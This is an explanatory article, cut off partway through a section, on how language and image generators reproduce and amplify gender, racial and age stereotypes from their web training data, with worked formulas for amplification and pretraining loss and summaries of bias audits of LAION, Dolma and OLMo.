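# How language and image generators reproduce and amplify stereotypes from their training data

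## Generating from probabilities, and what counts as bias

Language models, which power assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, write text, and image generators such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E make pictures from written requests. Both learn which words and images tend to go together from very large collections of human-made material, much of it from the web, and both pick up stereotypes as they do. A stereotype here is a link between a social group and a role, trait or setting that people or machines apply by default, such as that engineers are men, nurses are women, or housekeepers in the United States are Hispanic.

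A request for a short story about an engineer, or for a photo of one, leaves the engineer's gender open. But most stories soon give the engineer a name or a pronoun, and most viewers will see a man or a woman in a photographed face. A prompt like this, which leaves open an attribute that the output must show or imply, is underspecified. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) explains that researchers who study gender and occupation write such prompts on purpose, to see which gender the model supplies.

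### Drawing the next word

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Gemini models, a token is about four characters, so 100 tokens are roughly 60 to 80 words, according to Google Cloud's documentation. The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. Suppose the text is "The engineer opened the laptop and checked", and the model gives "his" 60%, "her" 20%, and divides the other 20% among "the", "their" and everything else (the numbers are invented). The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next token.

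These are conditional probabilities, since each depends on the prompt and on everything drawn so far. For a prompt c and tokens t₁ to tₙ, the probability of the whole text is a product:

P(t₁, …, tₙ | c) = P(t₁ | c) × P(t₂ | c, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | c, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Once a model has used "her" for an engineer, "she" becomes very likely in the next sentence and "he" very unlikely, so the engineer will probably stay a woman to the end of the story. Across a thousand such stories, most of the gender skew therefore comes from the first token in each that indicates the engineer's gender.

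Most of these systems draw their output at random according to the model's probabilities, although people often say they simply output the most likely thing. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and the system always takes the most probable token only when temperature is 0. Gemini models run by default at 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 2, according to Google Cloud. A temperature of 1.0 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, although other settings may still discard unlikely tokens before the draw.

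Whether a model samples or always takes the top choice matters a lot for minorities. Suppose women are 25% of the engineers in the training text and the model has learned this proportion exactly. A hundred requests for an engineer will yield about 25 women if it samples, and none if it always takes the top choice.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, make the same point with photographs of women who work in healthcare. The pictures don't show whether a woman is a doctor or a nurse, and the dataset has twice as many nurses as doctors. A classifier built for accuracy labels every new photograph "nurse", because that label is always more likely to be correct. A system that samples from the probabilities gives that label to a random two-thirds of the photographs, which preserves the dataset's proportions. If a model has learned its data imperfectly but its probabilities are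 within some small distance of the true ones, the proportions in its sampled output are also within that distance of the true proportions, which isn't guaranteed when a model always picks the most likely answer.

A model that matched its training data and sampled from what it had learned would reproduce the skew in those data without increasing it. Amplification occurs when the output is more skewed than the training data. Seshadri and colleagues call this a paradox because training pushes a model to fit its data.

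Still, the common statement comes close to describing what some released systems produce. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four language models write more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 American occupations, at default temperature settings. Two of the models, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, gave every profile in the typical occupation the same gender. This is modal output, the same answer repeated where one would expect variety. Sampling alone cannot produce it from balanced probabilities. Either the training data were already that lopsided for requests of this kind, or some step between the data and sampling moved probability toward the majority. The reasons a skew passes from the data into the output may therefore be quite different from the reasons it grows on the way.

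### From noise to a picture

The same question about the engineer is open when a system generates an image, but the process that resolves it is different. Many image generators are diffusion models. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes how these models learn to reverse a process that gradually turns data into noise. During training, the developers add random noise to a photograph in many small steps and teach a network to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise, and the network removes a little at a time until an image remains.

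A separate network, the text encoder, converts the prompt into numbers that guide the denoising network. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) outlines how Stable Diffusion and similar systems denoise a compressed version of the image, which a third component expands into the final picture. All three components learned from data, either their own or shared, so each can introduce a skew.

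A diffusion model forms a figure gradually as it removes noise, so no single step corresponds to drawing "her" instead of "his". But the image is still a sample from a conditional distribution, p(image | prompt), which is how *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) states the goal, and new starting noise produces a different engineer from the same prompt. Seshadri and colleagues used this variation to measure gender defaults in Stable Diffusion. They wrote four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", for each of 62 occupations, and generated 500 images per prompt from varying noise. The share of women among those images estimates the probability that the model generates a woman when the prompt doesn't specify gender.

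### Three yardsticks

Researchers judge whether that share is skewed by comparing it with one of three baselines: the training data, real-world statistics or equal shares. These baselines differ widely for engineers. Seshadri and colleagues sampled training images whose captions contained the word "engineer", and 25% of the people in them were women. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 710,000 women among the 3,675,000 people in architecture and engineering occupations in 2025, or 19%. Equal shares would mean 50%.

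| Women among generated engineers | Against training images (25%) | Against US workforce (19%) | Against equal shares (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 points below | 9 points below | 40 points below |
| 19% | 6 points below | matches | 31 points below |
| 25% | matches | 6 points above | 25 points below |
| 50% | 25 points above | 31 points above | matches |

A generator that drew women 25% of the time would match its training data. It would also show a slightly higher share of women than the profession has in the United States, and half the share needed for equal representation.

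The choice between them depends on what one wants to know. Comparing output with the training data shows whether the model added anything of its own, but the training data have no moral standing as a target. Workforce figures are a natural target for a picture of the profession as it is, but van der Linden and colleagues treat them as a descriptive baseline rather than an ideal, because output that mirrors an unequal workforce can make the inequality look natural. The figures also depend on the country, year and occupational category chosen. For engineers, the same audit used a figure of 15% women, from 2023 data, where the broader 2025 category gives 19%. Equal shares avoid those choices but misinform anyone who takes the pictures as a guide to who does the job now. This may be a real problem, since Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which images changed people's beliefs about how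 groups are distributed in the world.

"Amplification" is a confusing term because researchers measure it against different baselines. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) counts an occupation as amplified when its majority gender has a larger share of the generated images than of the US workforce. By that test, a model that copied its training images perfectly could still amplify bias if those images were more lopsided than the workforce. Seshadri and colleagues use the word only for comparisons with the training data and point out that the two baselines are for different questions. Their narrower definition is better for tracing causes, because separating the bias a model inherited from the bias it added requires a comparison with the training data.

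Skew can also run against the stereotype. In their audit, van der Linden and colleagues found that 78% of the engineers Gemini 2.5 described were women. They interpreted this share, which is well above half and far above the workforce figure, as a sign of overcorrection. An earlier, more conspicuous failure came in February 2024, when Google paused the Gemini app's generation of images of people after it had produced historically implausible ones, including people of color as Nazi soldiers. This attempt to correct skew failed because, according to *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), Google's tuning to show a range of people had not accounted for cases that should not show one.

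### A measure of amplification

For an attribute with two values, Seshadri and colleagues measure amplification as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. Each term is a distance from an even split, so A is the extra distance that the output has travelled. Stable Diffusion's engineers were 10% women, against 25% in training:

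A = |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points

The measure treats both genders alike, so an occupation that goes from 80% women in the training data to 95% in the output also scores 15. A negative score means that the output is closer to even than the training data. The measure does not account for a change in which gender is the majority. If women were 30% of the training images and 70% of the output, A would be zero, and Seshadri and colleagues leave such occupations out of their averages. With the 15% workforce figure standing in for T, Gemini's engineers score −7, a modest reduction in skew, though few people would describe a jump from 15% to 78% that way.

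The approach goes back to *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), a study of software that labels photographs. Men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking images in the software's training set but in only 16% of its predictions for new images, a score of 17 points under the formula above. The software picked the highest-scoring combination of labels for each picture, so some amplification is expected, as in the nurse example. Stable Diffusion draws samples instead, so its 15 points need another explanation.

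Part of the amplification comes from the choice of T. The 25% covers every sampled caption that mentions an engineer, including those that state the engineer's gender. Women appear in 40% of the images whose captions state a gender, but in only about 10% of the rest. The second group is the closer match to the test prompts, which never state a gender. With T at 10, amplification for engineers vanishes. I would not conclude from one occupation that image models never amplify, but the result does mean that an amplification score depends on which training captions are used for comparison and how closely they match the prompts.

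G and T are estimates. A classifier labeled each face as one of two genders based on appearance, and the researchers dropped any image for which its confidence was below 90%.

### Who appears, and how

Everything so far concerns counts of who appears. A generator could draw as many women as men and still put the men at the whiteboard and the women beside it, smiling. The formula would not detect this difference in how they are portrayed. In their survey, Smith and colleagues make the same distinction between representation bias, where the output favors some groups over others, and stereotyping bias, where it links groups to roles, traits, settings or visual cues that the prompt did not ask for. The two sometimes overlap. One of their examples of stereotyping is an image model that responded to "a person stealing" with dark-skinned figures, which could equally be recorded as a count of skin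 tones under a loaded prompt.

Still, how often a model depicts a group and how it depicts them need separate tests, because one can change without the other. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) prompted successive versions of OLMo 3, an openly published language model, for short life stories of workers in 15 occupations. Half of the stories came from prompts that stated the worker's gender, so the number of men and women was fixed and only the content could differ. In these stories, every version from the later training stages wrote more varied stories about men than the base model, which was trained only on a large text collection. The increase was 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For women, it was 0.27 after the first of those stages and not statistically significant after the other two. When the prompts left gender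 out, the later versions made the worker a woman more often than the base model did. A researcher who only counted men and women would have found this shift but missed the smaller gain in variety in the stories about women.

Models can also understate a real gap. The profiles that van der Linden and colleagues collected included salaries. Across the occupations with usable US figures, men earned a median of $7,592 more than women. In the profiles from GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral, the three models with the most lopsided gender counts, the median gap was zero.

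## What the training data contain

Developers take much of their training text and images from the web. One large source is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2011. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) puts Common Crawl's April 2021 archive at about 3.1 billion pages. The LAION collections, which supplied the training images for Stable Diffusion, pair images from web pages with their alt text, the short description a page's author can attach to an image for people who cannot see it.

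Training data collected from the web contain what people chose to publish, and on some of the largest sites most of those people are men. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) cites studies showing that Reddit users and Wikipedia editors are disproportionately male. Men are also written about more. Fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies are of women, according to a count cited in *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024). *The Gender Gap Tracker*, which processes stories from seven Canadian news sites every day, found that women made up less than 30% of quoted sources between October 2018 and September 2020. A model trained on these stories learns from a gap that is partly due to who holds the jobs that reporters call about and partly due to whom the reporters choose to call.

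Pictures lean further towards men than text does. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, collected the top 100 Google Images results for each of 3,495 occupations and social roles, and hired people to label the gender of the faces. They scored each category from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). For the 685 occupations they could match to US workforce figures, the images averaged 0.15 and the workforce 0.08, so the average occupation was 57.5% men in the images and 54% in the workforce. Text from Google News averaged 0. The text scores measure how closely an occupation's name is associated with words for men or women, so they don't convert into percentages of people.

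One reason for the difference is that a writer can leave gender out, as in "The doctor administered the test", while a photograph of a doctor almost always suggests it. Someone illustrating an article about doctors has to pick a man or a woman, even if the article mentions neither.

### What people leave unsaid

People seldom write down what their readers already assume. Linguists call the resulting gap between text and the world reporting bias. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples that "people murder" is a more common phrase than "people breathe", and "green banana" more common than "yellow banana". A caption writer who thinks of engineers as men will write "female engineer" under a photograph of a woman but just "engineer" under a photograph of a man.

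Kamath and colleagues did not study gender, but the LAION captions for engineers that Seshadri and colleagues examined fit the pattern. Women's shares of 40% where the caption indicates gender and 10% where it does not can average out to 25% only if about half of the captions indicate gender. For 1,000 captions, that gives roughly the following numbers:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
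| Caption indicates gender | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Caption does not | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| All captions | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Caption writers indicated gender for about 80% of the women and 40% of the men. These figures include first names, so not every indication is a remark on something unusual.

This habit affects the two kinds of model differently. An image model is trained on pictures as well as captions, so it learns that "engineer" with no stated gender goes with a man nine times out of ten, and most users type the word that way. A language model is trained only on text, which may well contain "female engineer" more often than "male engineer", even though most engineers are men. It has to learn that engineers are usually men from the names and pronouns nearby.

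A larger collection does not solve the problem, because the people who write the additional captions have the same habits. Kamath and colleagues studied how captions describe position, number, time and absence. They estimate that only 0.1% of LAION captions describe where one visible thing is in relation to another, while the word "black" alone appears in 3.2%. Models trained on more data, or on captions translated from other languages, did not acquire the missing skills by default. Caption writers given more detailed instructions mentioned number and position two to three times as often for the same photographs. Developers could also ask them to state gender, but the writers would often have to guess it from appearance.

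### Gendered words in Dolma

Few developers publish the text they train on. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception: it released Dolma, the collection of about three trillion tokens behind its first OLMo models. Thaler and colleagues used it to measure how often occupations appear alongside words for men and women. For each of 220 occupations they retrieved 100,000 documents, split them into sentences, and counted gendered words such as "he", "father" and "she" in the sentences that named the occupation. An occupation's female share is then

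F = female words / (female words + male words)

Women's share in Dolma was above 50% for only 28 of the 220 occupations. It was highest for homemaker, at 84.8%, and most of the other 27 were in care, housework or support. For most occupations, women's share was also lower in Dolma than in the US workforce.

Thaler and colleagues also scored whole sectors by their distance from an even split between male and female words. Architecture and engineering scored 0.31, which corresponds to about 81% male words. That matches men's share of the sector's US workforce in 2025, so the text does not necessarily exaggerate every imbalance. However, sector scores can obscure imbalances in individual occupations. Cleaning scored 0.02, or almost even, although the sector includes homemaker.

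Counts like these can cover far more text than anyone could read, and they measure which words appear near each other in the text a model is trained on. The next section uses them as the baseline for OLMo's output. But they do not show whether the gendered word refers to the worker. "The nurse asked the patient whether he had taken his tablets" adds two male words to the count for nurses. The method also counts words, not people, so a sentence with three uses of "he" has three times the weight of a sentence with one. It misses first names and any pronoun in the sentence after the one that mentions the occupation.

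The choice of occupation words also affects the result. Thaler and colleagues replaced many masculine job titles with neutral ones, but kept "waiter", "headmaster" and "postmaster". A waitress in the text never counts towards "waiter", which biases the result for that occupation towards men however many waitresses Dolma describes. Other entries, such as "model" and "conductor", have unrelated meanings. The figure of 28 also gives a rare job the same weight as a common one. It strongly supports the finding that male words surround most occupations in Dolma, but is a poor guide to how many men and women the text describes.

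### Audits of LAION

Birhane and colleagues audited LAION-400M, a collection of about 414 million image-text pairs, soon after its release in 2021. When they typed ordinary words into its search tool, even terms weakly linked to women, such as "aunty" or "Latina", returned pornographic images. The search tool could have caused this, so they also checked the captions and web addresses for seven terms, including "porn", "sex" and "hot". At least one of the seven appeared in the caption or web address of 34% of images captioned "desi", a word for people and things from South Asia, 28% of those captioned "Latina", and 16% of those captioned "nun".

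That test was crude, since "hot" and "adult" have many innocent uses. But the collection's own automatic flag was not obviously better. It rated explicit content as unlikely for 9,327 of the 11,782 "desi" images that the word test caught.

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label almost 200 million human figures across the whole collection by apparent gender and ethnicity. The software labeled about 42% as men and 35% as women, with the rest unclear or mixed. More than half of the figures could not be assigned an ethnicity. White people made up about 28% of all figures, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group.

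Crime-related words in the captions were also unevenly distributed across groups. Girrbach and colleagues selected images whose captions contained any of 63 such words and compared the people in them with those in the collection as a whole. Men's share was 57% higher than expected, Black people's 51% higher, and Middle Eastern people's 206% higher, or about three times the expected share. The shares of White and East Asian people were each 22% lower. As with the sentences in Dolma, the method does not show how the word relates to the person. A man in a picture captioned with a crime word could be a suspect, a victim or a judge. The training data don't label this distinction for an image model either, so the association can still influence the images it generates.

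LAION-5B, the much larger successor that Stable Diffusion was trained on, went offline in 2023 after researchers reported harmful content, and a cleaned version followed in 2024. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) sampled about a million links from the cleaned version. Fewer than half still worked, and the retrieved images contained 79,902 usable faces. Adults aged 20 to 39 were heavily overrepresented, and 50% to 60% of the faces were White. Images with captions in languages other than English showed somewhat more racial variety but an even larger majority of men.

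The size of the male majority depends on the software used to measure it. One face classifier put men at 57% to 61%, and another at over 70%. In LAION-400M, where Girrbach and colleagues labeled whole figures, men were about 55% of those with a clear gender. Men are the majority in every measurement, but each would give researchers a different baseline for measuring amplification.

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also labeled facial expressions, and found that men were overrepresented among faces labeled angry and women among those labeled happy. On a scale where 0 means two labels are unrelated and 1 means they overlap as much as possible, men and anger scored 0.42, and women and happiness 0.19. I think this is weaker evidence than the counts of men and women. All the expression labels came from a single classifier, which is right about 66% of the time on its test set, and a classifier that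 had learned to label men's neutral faces as angry would produce the same result.

### Younger women and older men

Women were also overrepresented among the younger LAION faces, and men among the older ones. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan found the same gap where true ages were available, so their result did not depend on a classifier, which might misjudge women's ages. They studied almost 1.4 million online images and videos, including photographs of celebrities with known birth dates. Women were on average 6.5 years younger than men in images from the film database IMDb, and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia.

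Celebrities are a special case, because film studios do cast younger women. For ordinary occupations, the US census shows no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce, yet women looked younger than men in Google Images results. In sales, production and service work, women were older than men in the census in every year examined but looked younger in the images. Guilbeault and colleagues could compare the images with the census only for whole industries, because their census data did not break down each occupation by both age and gender.

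They looked for the same link in text by examining how nine language models represent the 3,495 categories. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, the more strongly a category was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with old age, with a correlation of 0.87. The other eight models showed similar patterns. This is indirect evidence about the text, since the models' training could have strengthened the link. Still, it suggests that flattering photographs aren't the only cause of the age gap.

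A collection with equal numbers of male and female doctors could still teach a model that the women are 30 and the men 50.

### When filters remove women

Developers usually filter web data before training on it, and a filter unrelated to gender can still change the balance between men and women. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes filters that removed sexual and violent pictures from the image generator's training data. OpenAI tested the filters by training two copies of an earlier image model, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the copy trained on the full data produced more men than women, while the copy trained on the filtered data produced almost only men.

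OpenAI suggested two causes. The original data may have shown women in sexualized settings more often, so that even an accurate filter would remove more images of women than of men. The filter may also have been more likely to classify a picture as sexual if it showed a woman. OpenAI had set the filter to catch as much as possible, even if that meant more false alarms, and it discarded about 5% of the data, most of which broke no rule.

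Filtering reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. If the two words had started out equally common, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to about 48% of their combined uses. This small overall shift does not explain why women almost disappeared from the pictures of CEOs. The filter may have affected some kinds of picture much more than others, or the model may have amplified the change.

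OpenAI's remedy was to give some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its example, a dataset starts with equal numbers of cat and dog images, and a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. This leaves two cat images for every dog image, so counting each dog image twice restores the balance.

Real images don't come sorted into such groups, so OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether a given image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection. The weight of an image is

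w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% probability of being from the unfiltered collection, the image gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. In the example with cats and dogs, an ideal classifier using only the species would give each dog a weight of 1.5 and each cat 0.75, the same two-to-one ratio. OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier simple because the aim was to find the broad kinds of image that the filter had made less common, and a more powerful classifier could have learned the filter's exact rule instead.

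After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within about 1% of their original values, and the model's pictures became much more like those of the unfiltered version. Reweighting was meant only to undo the effects of filtering, so the model still had whatever skew was in the original data. Reweighting also cannot restore the variety of the deleted pictures, because it only gives the remaining ones more weight.

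For DALL·E 3, OpenAI filtered sexual and violent images less aggressively than before and combined these broad filters with narrower ones for the worst material, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). One reason it gave was to reduce bias against generating women.

### Training on generated material

Developers now collect AI-generated text and images from the web and use them to train new models. Rare cases are the most likely to disappear in this loop. Suppose 1% of the people in a dataset belong to some group, and each new model trains only on 200 samples from the previous one. The chance that a given round includes nobody from the group is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. After such a round, the next model and its successors have no examples of the group to learn from. With millions of samples per round, a group of this size would take vastly longer to disappear by chance alone.

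Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, present the theory for a simple case. A model fits a bell curve to n data points, draws n new points from the curve, and fits again. If the new points replace the old ones each time, the variance (a measure of spread) eventually shrinks to zero, and every sample is the same. If the new points are added to the real data and all earlier samples, the expected variance settles at a fixed fraction of the original:

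sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

The variance is 99% of the original with 200 points per round, and still 84% with 10. Keeping the real data therefore prevents the collapse, at least when nobody selects among the generated samples.

In practice, developers select which generated samples to keep, usually for quality. Qiao and colleagues prove that if each round keeps only the samples closest to some preferred target, the variance falls to zero even when all the real data stay in the pool, because each round adds more near-identical samples and the real data become a shrinking share of the total. They focus on a hospital or bank that judges generated records against its own limited ones, but they note that selecting outputs by human preference has a similar effect. A filter that favored portraits resembling the typical LAION face would presumably remove portraits of older women early on.

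That last step is an inference, because the theorems are about spread in general, not about any particular social group. Variance is also a poor guide to whether a small group survives, since a dataset can keep 99% of its variance and still lose a group that makes up 1% of the data. A loss of variety also doesn't always change the ratio of men to women. Taori and Hashimoto's argument about sampling implies that a model that has learned its data well roughly preserves the proportions in it, with a small error that can build up over many rounds.

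The evidence is firmer that generated text is already skewed before it is used to train a model. In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using male and female names matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. Applicants with female names were on average 1.6 years younger than those with male names and had almost a year less experience. Training a model on these résumés would expose it to the web's age gap again in new text, but Guilbeault and colleagues did not do this, so their experiment cannot show whether the gap would grow.

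## How training turns frequencies in text into probabilities

Once developers have collected and filtered their text, they train a language model to predict each token in it from the tokens before. Developers call this stage pretraining, and its product is the base model. At every position, a formula called the loss scores the prediction, using the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

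loss = −log p

The loss is 0 if the model gave a probability of 1 to the token that appears in the training text, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. The training software repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model to lower the average loss.

### Why the lowest loss is a copy of the data

Suppose that after some context the next word is "he" 75 times in 100 and "she" the other 25 times. If the model gives "he" a probability of q and "she" the rest, its average loss is

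L(q) = −0.75 log q − 0.25 log(1 − q)

With natural logarithms, this gives:

| Probability of "he" (q) | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.612 |
| 0.75 | 0.562 |
| 0.90 | 0.655 |
| 0.99 | 1.159 |

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

−0.75/q + 0.25/(1 − q) = 0

Multiplying out gives 0.75(1 − q) = 0.25q, so q = 0.75.

The individual training steps balance at the same point. Each "he" in the text pushes the model's score for "he" up in proportion to 1 − q, and each "she" pushes it down in proportion to q. At q = 0.9, the 75 cases of "he" push up by 75 × 0.1 = 7.5 and the 25 cases of "she" push down by 25 × 0.9 = 22.5, so q falls. At q = 0.75, both pushes are 18.75, so q stays the same.

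*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives the general version for any number of possible tokens. The average loss equals a constant plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the data and is zero only when the two match. In the example, the constant is 0.562, and giving "he" a probability of 90% adds 0.092 to the average loss.

An ideal learner would therefore reproduce a 75% majority without enlarging or shrinking it. Predicting an even split raises the loss by 0.131, more than predicting an exaggerated 90% does, so pretraining moves a model away from both equal shares and exaggeration.

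As the nurse example showed, this does not hold for single best guesses. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) adds that when cases are hard to tell apart, the best guess can be the same in nearly every case, even if the labels are almost balanced in the data.

Real base models seem to come fairly close to the ideal, at least on questions with a right answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining should leave no errors in confidence that are easy to fix. If a model were right only 60% of the time when it was 70% confident, lowering its confidence in all such cases would reduce the loss, so training should already have made that change. They tested this on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For each question they sampled many answers, grouped those with the same meaning,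 and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Confidence reliably matched accuracy when base models answered in a word or a sentence, but not in models that developers had further trained as assistants with reinforcement learning.

However, such a match is an average over many questions, so a model could pass the test while giving "he" too much probability for engineers and too little for librarians. The result makes large, systematic amplification during pretraining less likely, but it does not rule out errors for particular jobs.

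### Contexts that never recur

The example assumed that the same context occurs 100 times, which almost never happens in real text. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) checked whether word sequences from newer, human-written text appeared in the Pile, a training collection of 334 billion tokens. Only 5% of two-token sequences were absent from the Pile, but 98% of ten-token sequences were. For the same reason, an exact copy of the distribution behind the text would take a prohibitive amount of training data, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes.

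A prompt such as "On a typical day, the marine engineer" may never appear in the training data, so the model has to estimate the next word from similar sentences, such as those about other engineers or about ships. Simple counts still account for much of the model's output. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, built prediction rules from how often sequences of words occur in the training data. The rules picked the same most likely next word as the model in 79% of cases for a collection of simple stories and 68% for Wikipedia, though these figures don't measure whether they gave that word the same probability.

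A language model estimates probabilities partly from similar sentences, so associations in those sentences affect its predictions for new ones. Suppose the training text uses a pronoun for some rare engineering job only ten times, five times "he" and five times "she", while 80% of the pronouns for other engineers are "he". A model that treats the job partly as engineering will give "he" a probability above 50%. If all ten pronouns had been "he", the examples of other engineers would have lowered that probability below 100%. Generalization can therefore increase the skew for one job and reduce it for another. It is usually sensible, because ten examples are too few for a reliable prediction.

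The errors would raise the skew across most jobs only if they were in the same direction. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) describes an error that might have this effect. In controlled tests, language models gave well-formed sequences too little probability, and the shortfall was worse for rare sequences. If sentences about female welders are rarer than sentences about male welders, they would lose proportionally more probability, and the male share would rise. But the experiments did not involve gender, and the models gave too much probability to ill-formed sequences, so the missing probability did not simply go to the most common sentences.

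Models trained on identical text can also end up with different skews, which would not happen if every model copied its data perfectly. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares models of several sizes trained on the same data, some to predict the next token and others to fill in missing words. In sentences about occupations, the larger next-token models chose male pronouns less often than the smaller ones. The models that fill in missing words chose gender-neutral pronouns more often than the next-token models did, although both kinds still leaned male. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) found that amplification in classifiers also varied with model size, the amount of training data and the stage of training.

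The source of a model's preference is sometimes hard to find in its training data. In *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) tested 28 models on pairs of sentences that differed only in the pronoun and contained no word strongly associated with "he" or "she" in the Pile. For example, 22 of the 28 models preferred "We appreciate that he's here" to "We appreciate that she's here". They counted a model as neutral on a pair if neither version was more than 1.65 times as likely as the other. The models were neutral on only 9% to 41% of pairs.

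The researchers conclude that gendered word associations cannot be the only source of bias. However, their filter corrects for how common the two pronouns are overall. If "he" were twice as common as "she" in the Pile, a word that passed the filter could still appear near "he" twice as often, and a model that copied its data exactly would fail the test. This imbalance cannot be the whole explanation, because Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, favored "he" in the filtered sentences from an occupational test but "she" in short sentences written for the study. Combinations of words, which the filter ignores, may explain part of the difference.

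### Gender inside word representations

Researchers first found these associations in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language system. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues identified the main direction in which the embeddings of pairs such as "she" and "he" differ. Any other word's position along this direction measures how strongly the embeddings associate that word with women or men. A year later, Caliskan and colleagues used the similarity between embeddings to argue that systems trained on ordinary text pick up human-like biases from it.

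In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) applied the 2016 method to four recent language models and found such a direction in each. They tested each direction by guessing whether 470 first names were mostly female or mostly male from their positions along it alone. The guesses were right for 65% to 81% of the names, depending on the model and the guessing method, and were about as accurate as guesses from the full embedding.

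A name's position also shifted towards women when the sentence mentioned the job "nurse" and towards men when it mentioned "comedian". This suggests how an association can affect sentences that never occurred in training, because the word "nurse" changes how the model represents the person in any sentence that contains it. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) gives a simple example of the resulting output, in which GPT-2 tends to continue "The nurse said that" with "she" and "The doctor said that" with "he".

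Still, embeddings are an unreliable guide to output. An and colleagues found that feminine names often raised the probability of jobs held mostly by women, but the link was too weak to detect biased behavior from embeddings alone. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) report that in three assistant models, a user's stated demographic group changed an internal measure of the user's expertise more than it changed the reading level of the answers. Their evidence is clearer for income than for gender or race, for which they report no significant differences in the caption to their main comparison.

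### Changing the text and training again

A correlation between training text and a model's output does not prove that the text caused the output. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, tested for causation by changing the text. They used OLMo 2, whose developers published its training data and versions of the model saved during training. They gave the model sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and asked which person the pronoun referred to. They then picked out sentences that the model got right with the stereotypical pronoun and wrong with the other one.

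Nadkarni and colleagues then went back to an early saved version of the model, took the documents in the next stretch of training data that mentioned the professions in question, and changed every stereotypical pronoun to its opposite. After training on this altered stretch, the model had a smaller gap between stereotypical and reversed sentences than after training on the original. This held for both model sizes they tried and for both male-dominated and female-dominated professions. They regard the result as confirming an earlier experiment in *Pythia* (2023), which replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 7% of a model's training data.

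This is good evidence that the pronouns near a job title help to cause the bias, though they may not be the only cause. In a similar experiment on facts, Nadkarni and colleagues took a stretch of training text and removed every document that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". The model learned fewer of the facts, but its accuracy was still 31 to 67 points higher than it would have been if it had always given the most common answer. It must have learned the rest from earlier text or from less direct evidence, and models could learn stereotypes in the same way.

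*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also found that biases emerge very early in pretraining. It examined more than 780 saved versions of language models, covering 25 mixtures of pretraining data.

### OLMo 7B against its own training data

Thaler and colleagues compared a base model's output with the text it learned from, as the derivation requires. They used OLMo 7B, which was trained on 2.46 trillion tokens of Dolma, and the 220 occupations for which they had counted gendered words in Dolma. The model completed 23 sentence openings for each occupation, of which 13 were neutral (such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]"), five were flattering and five were unflattering.

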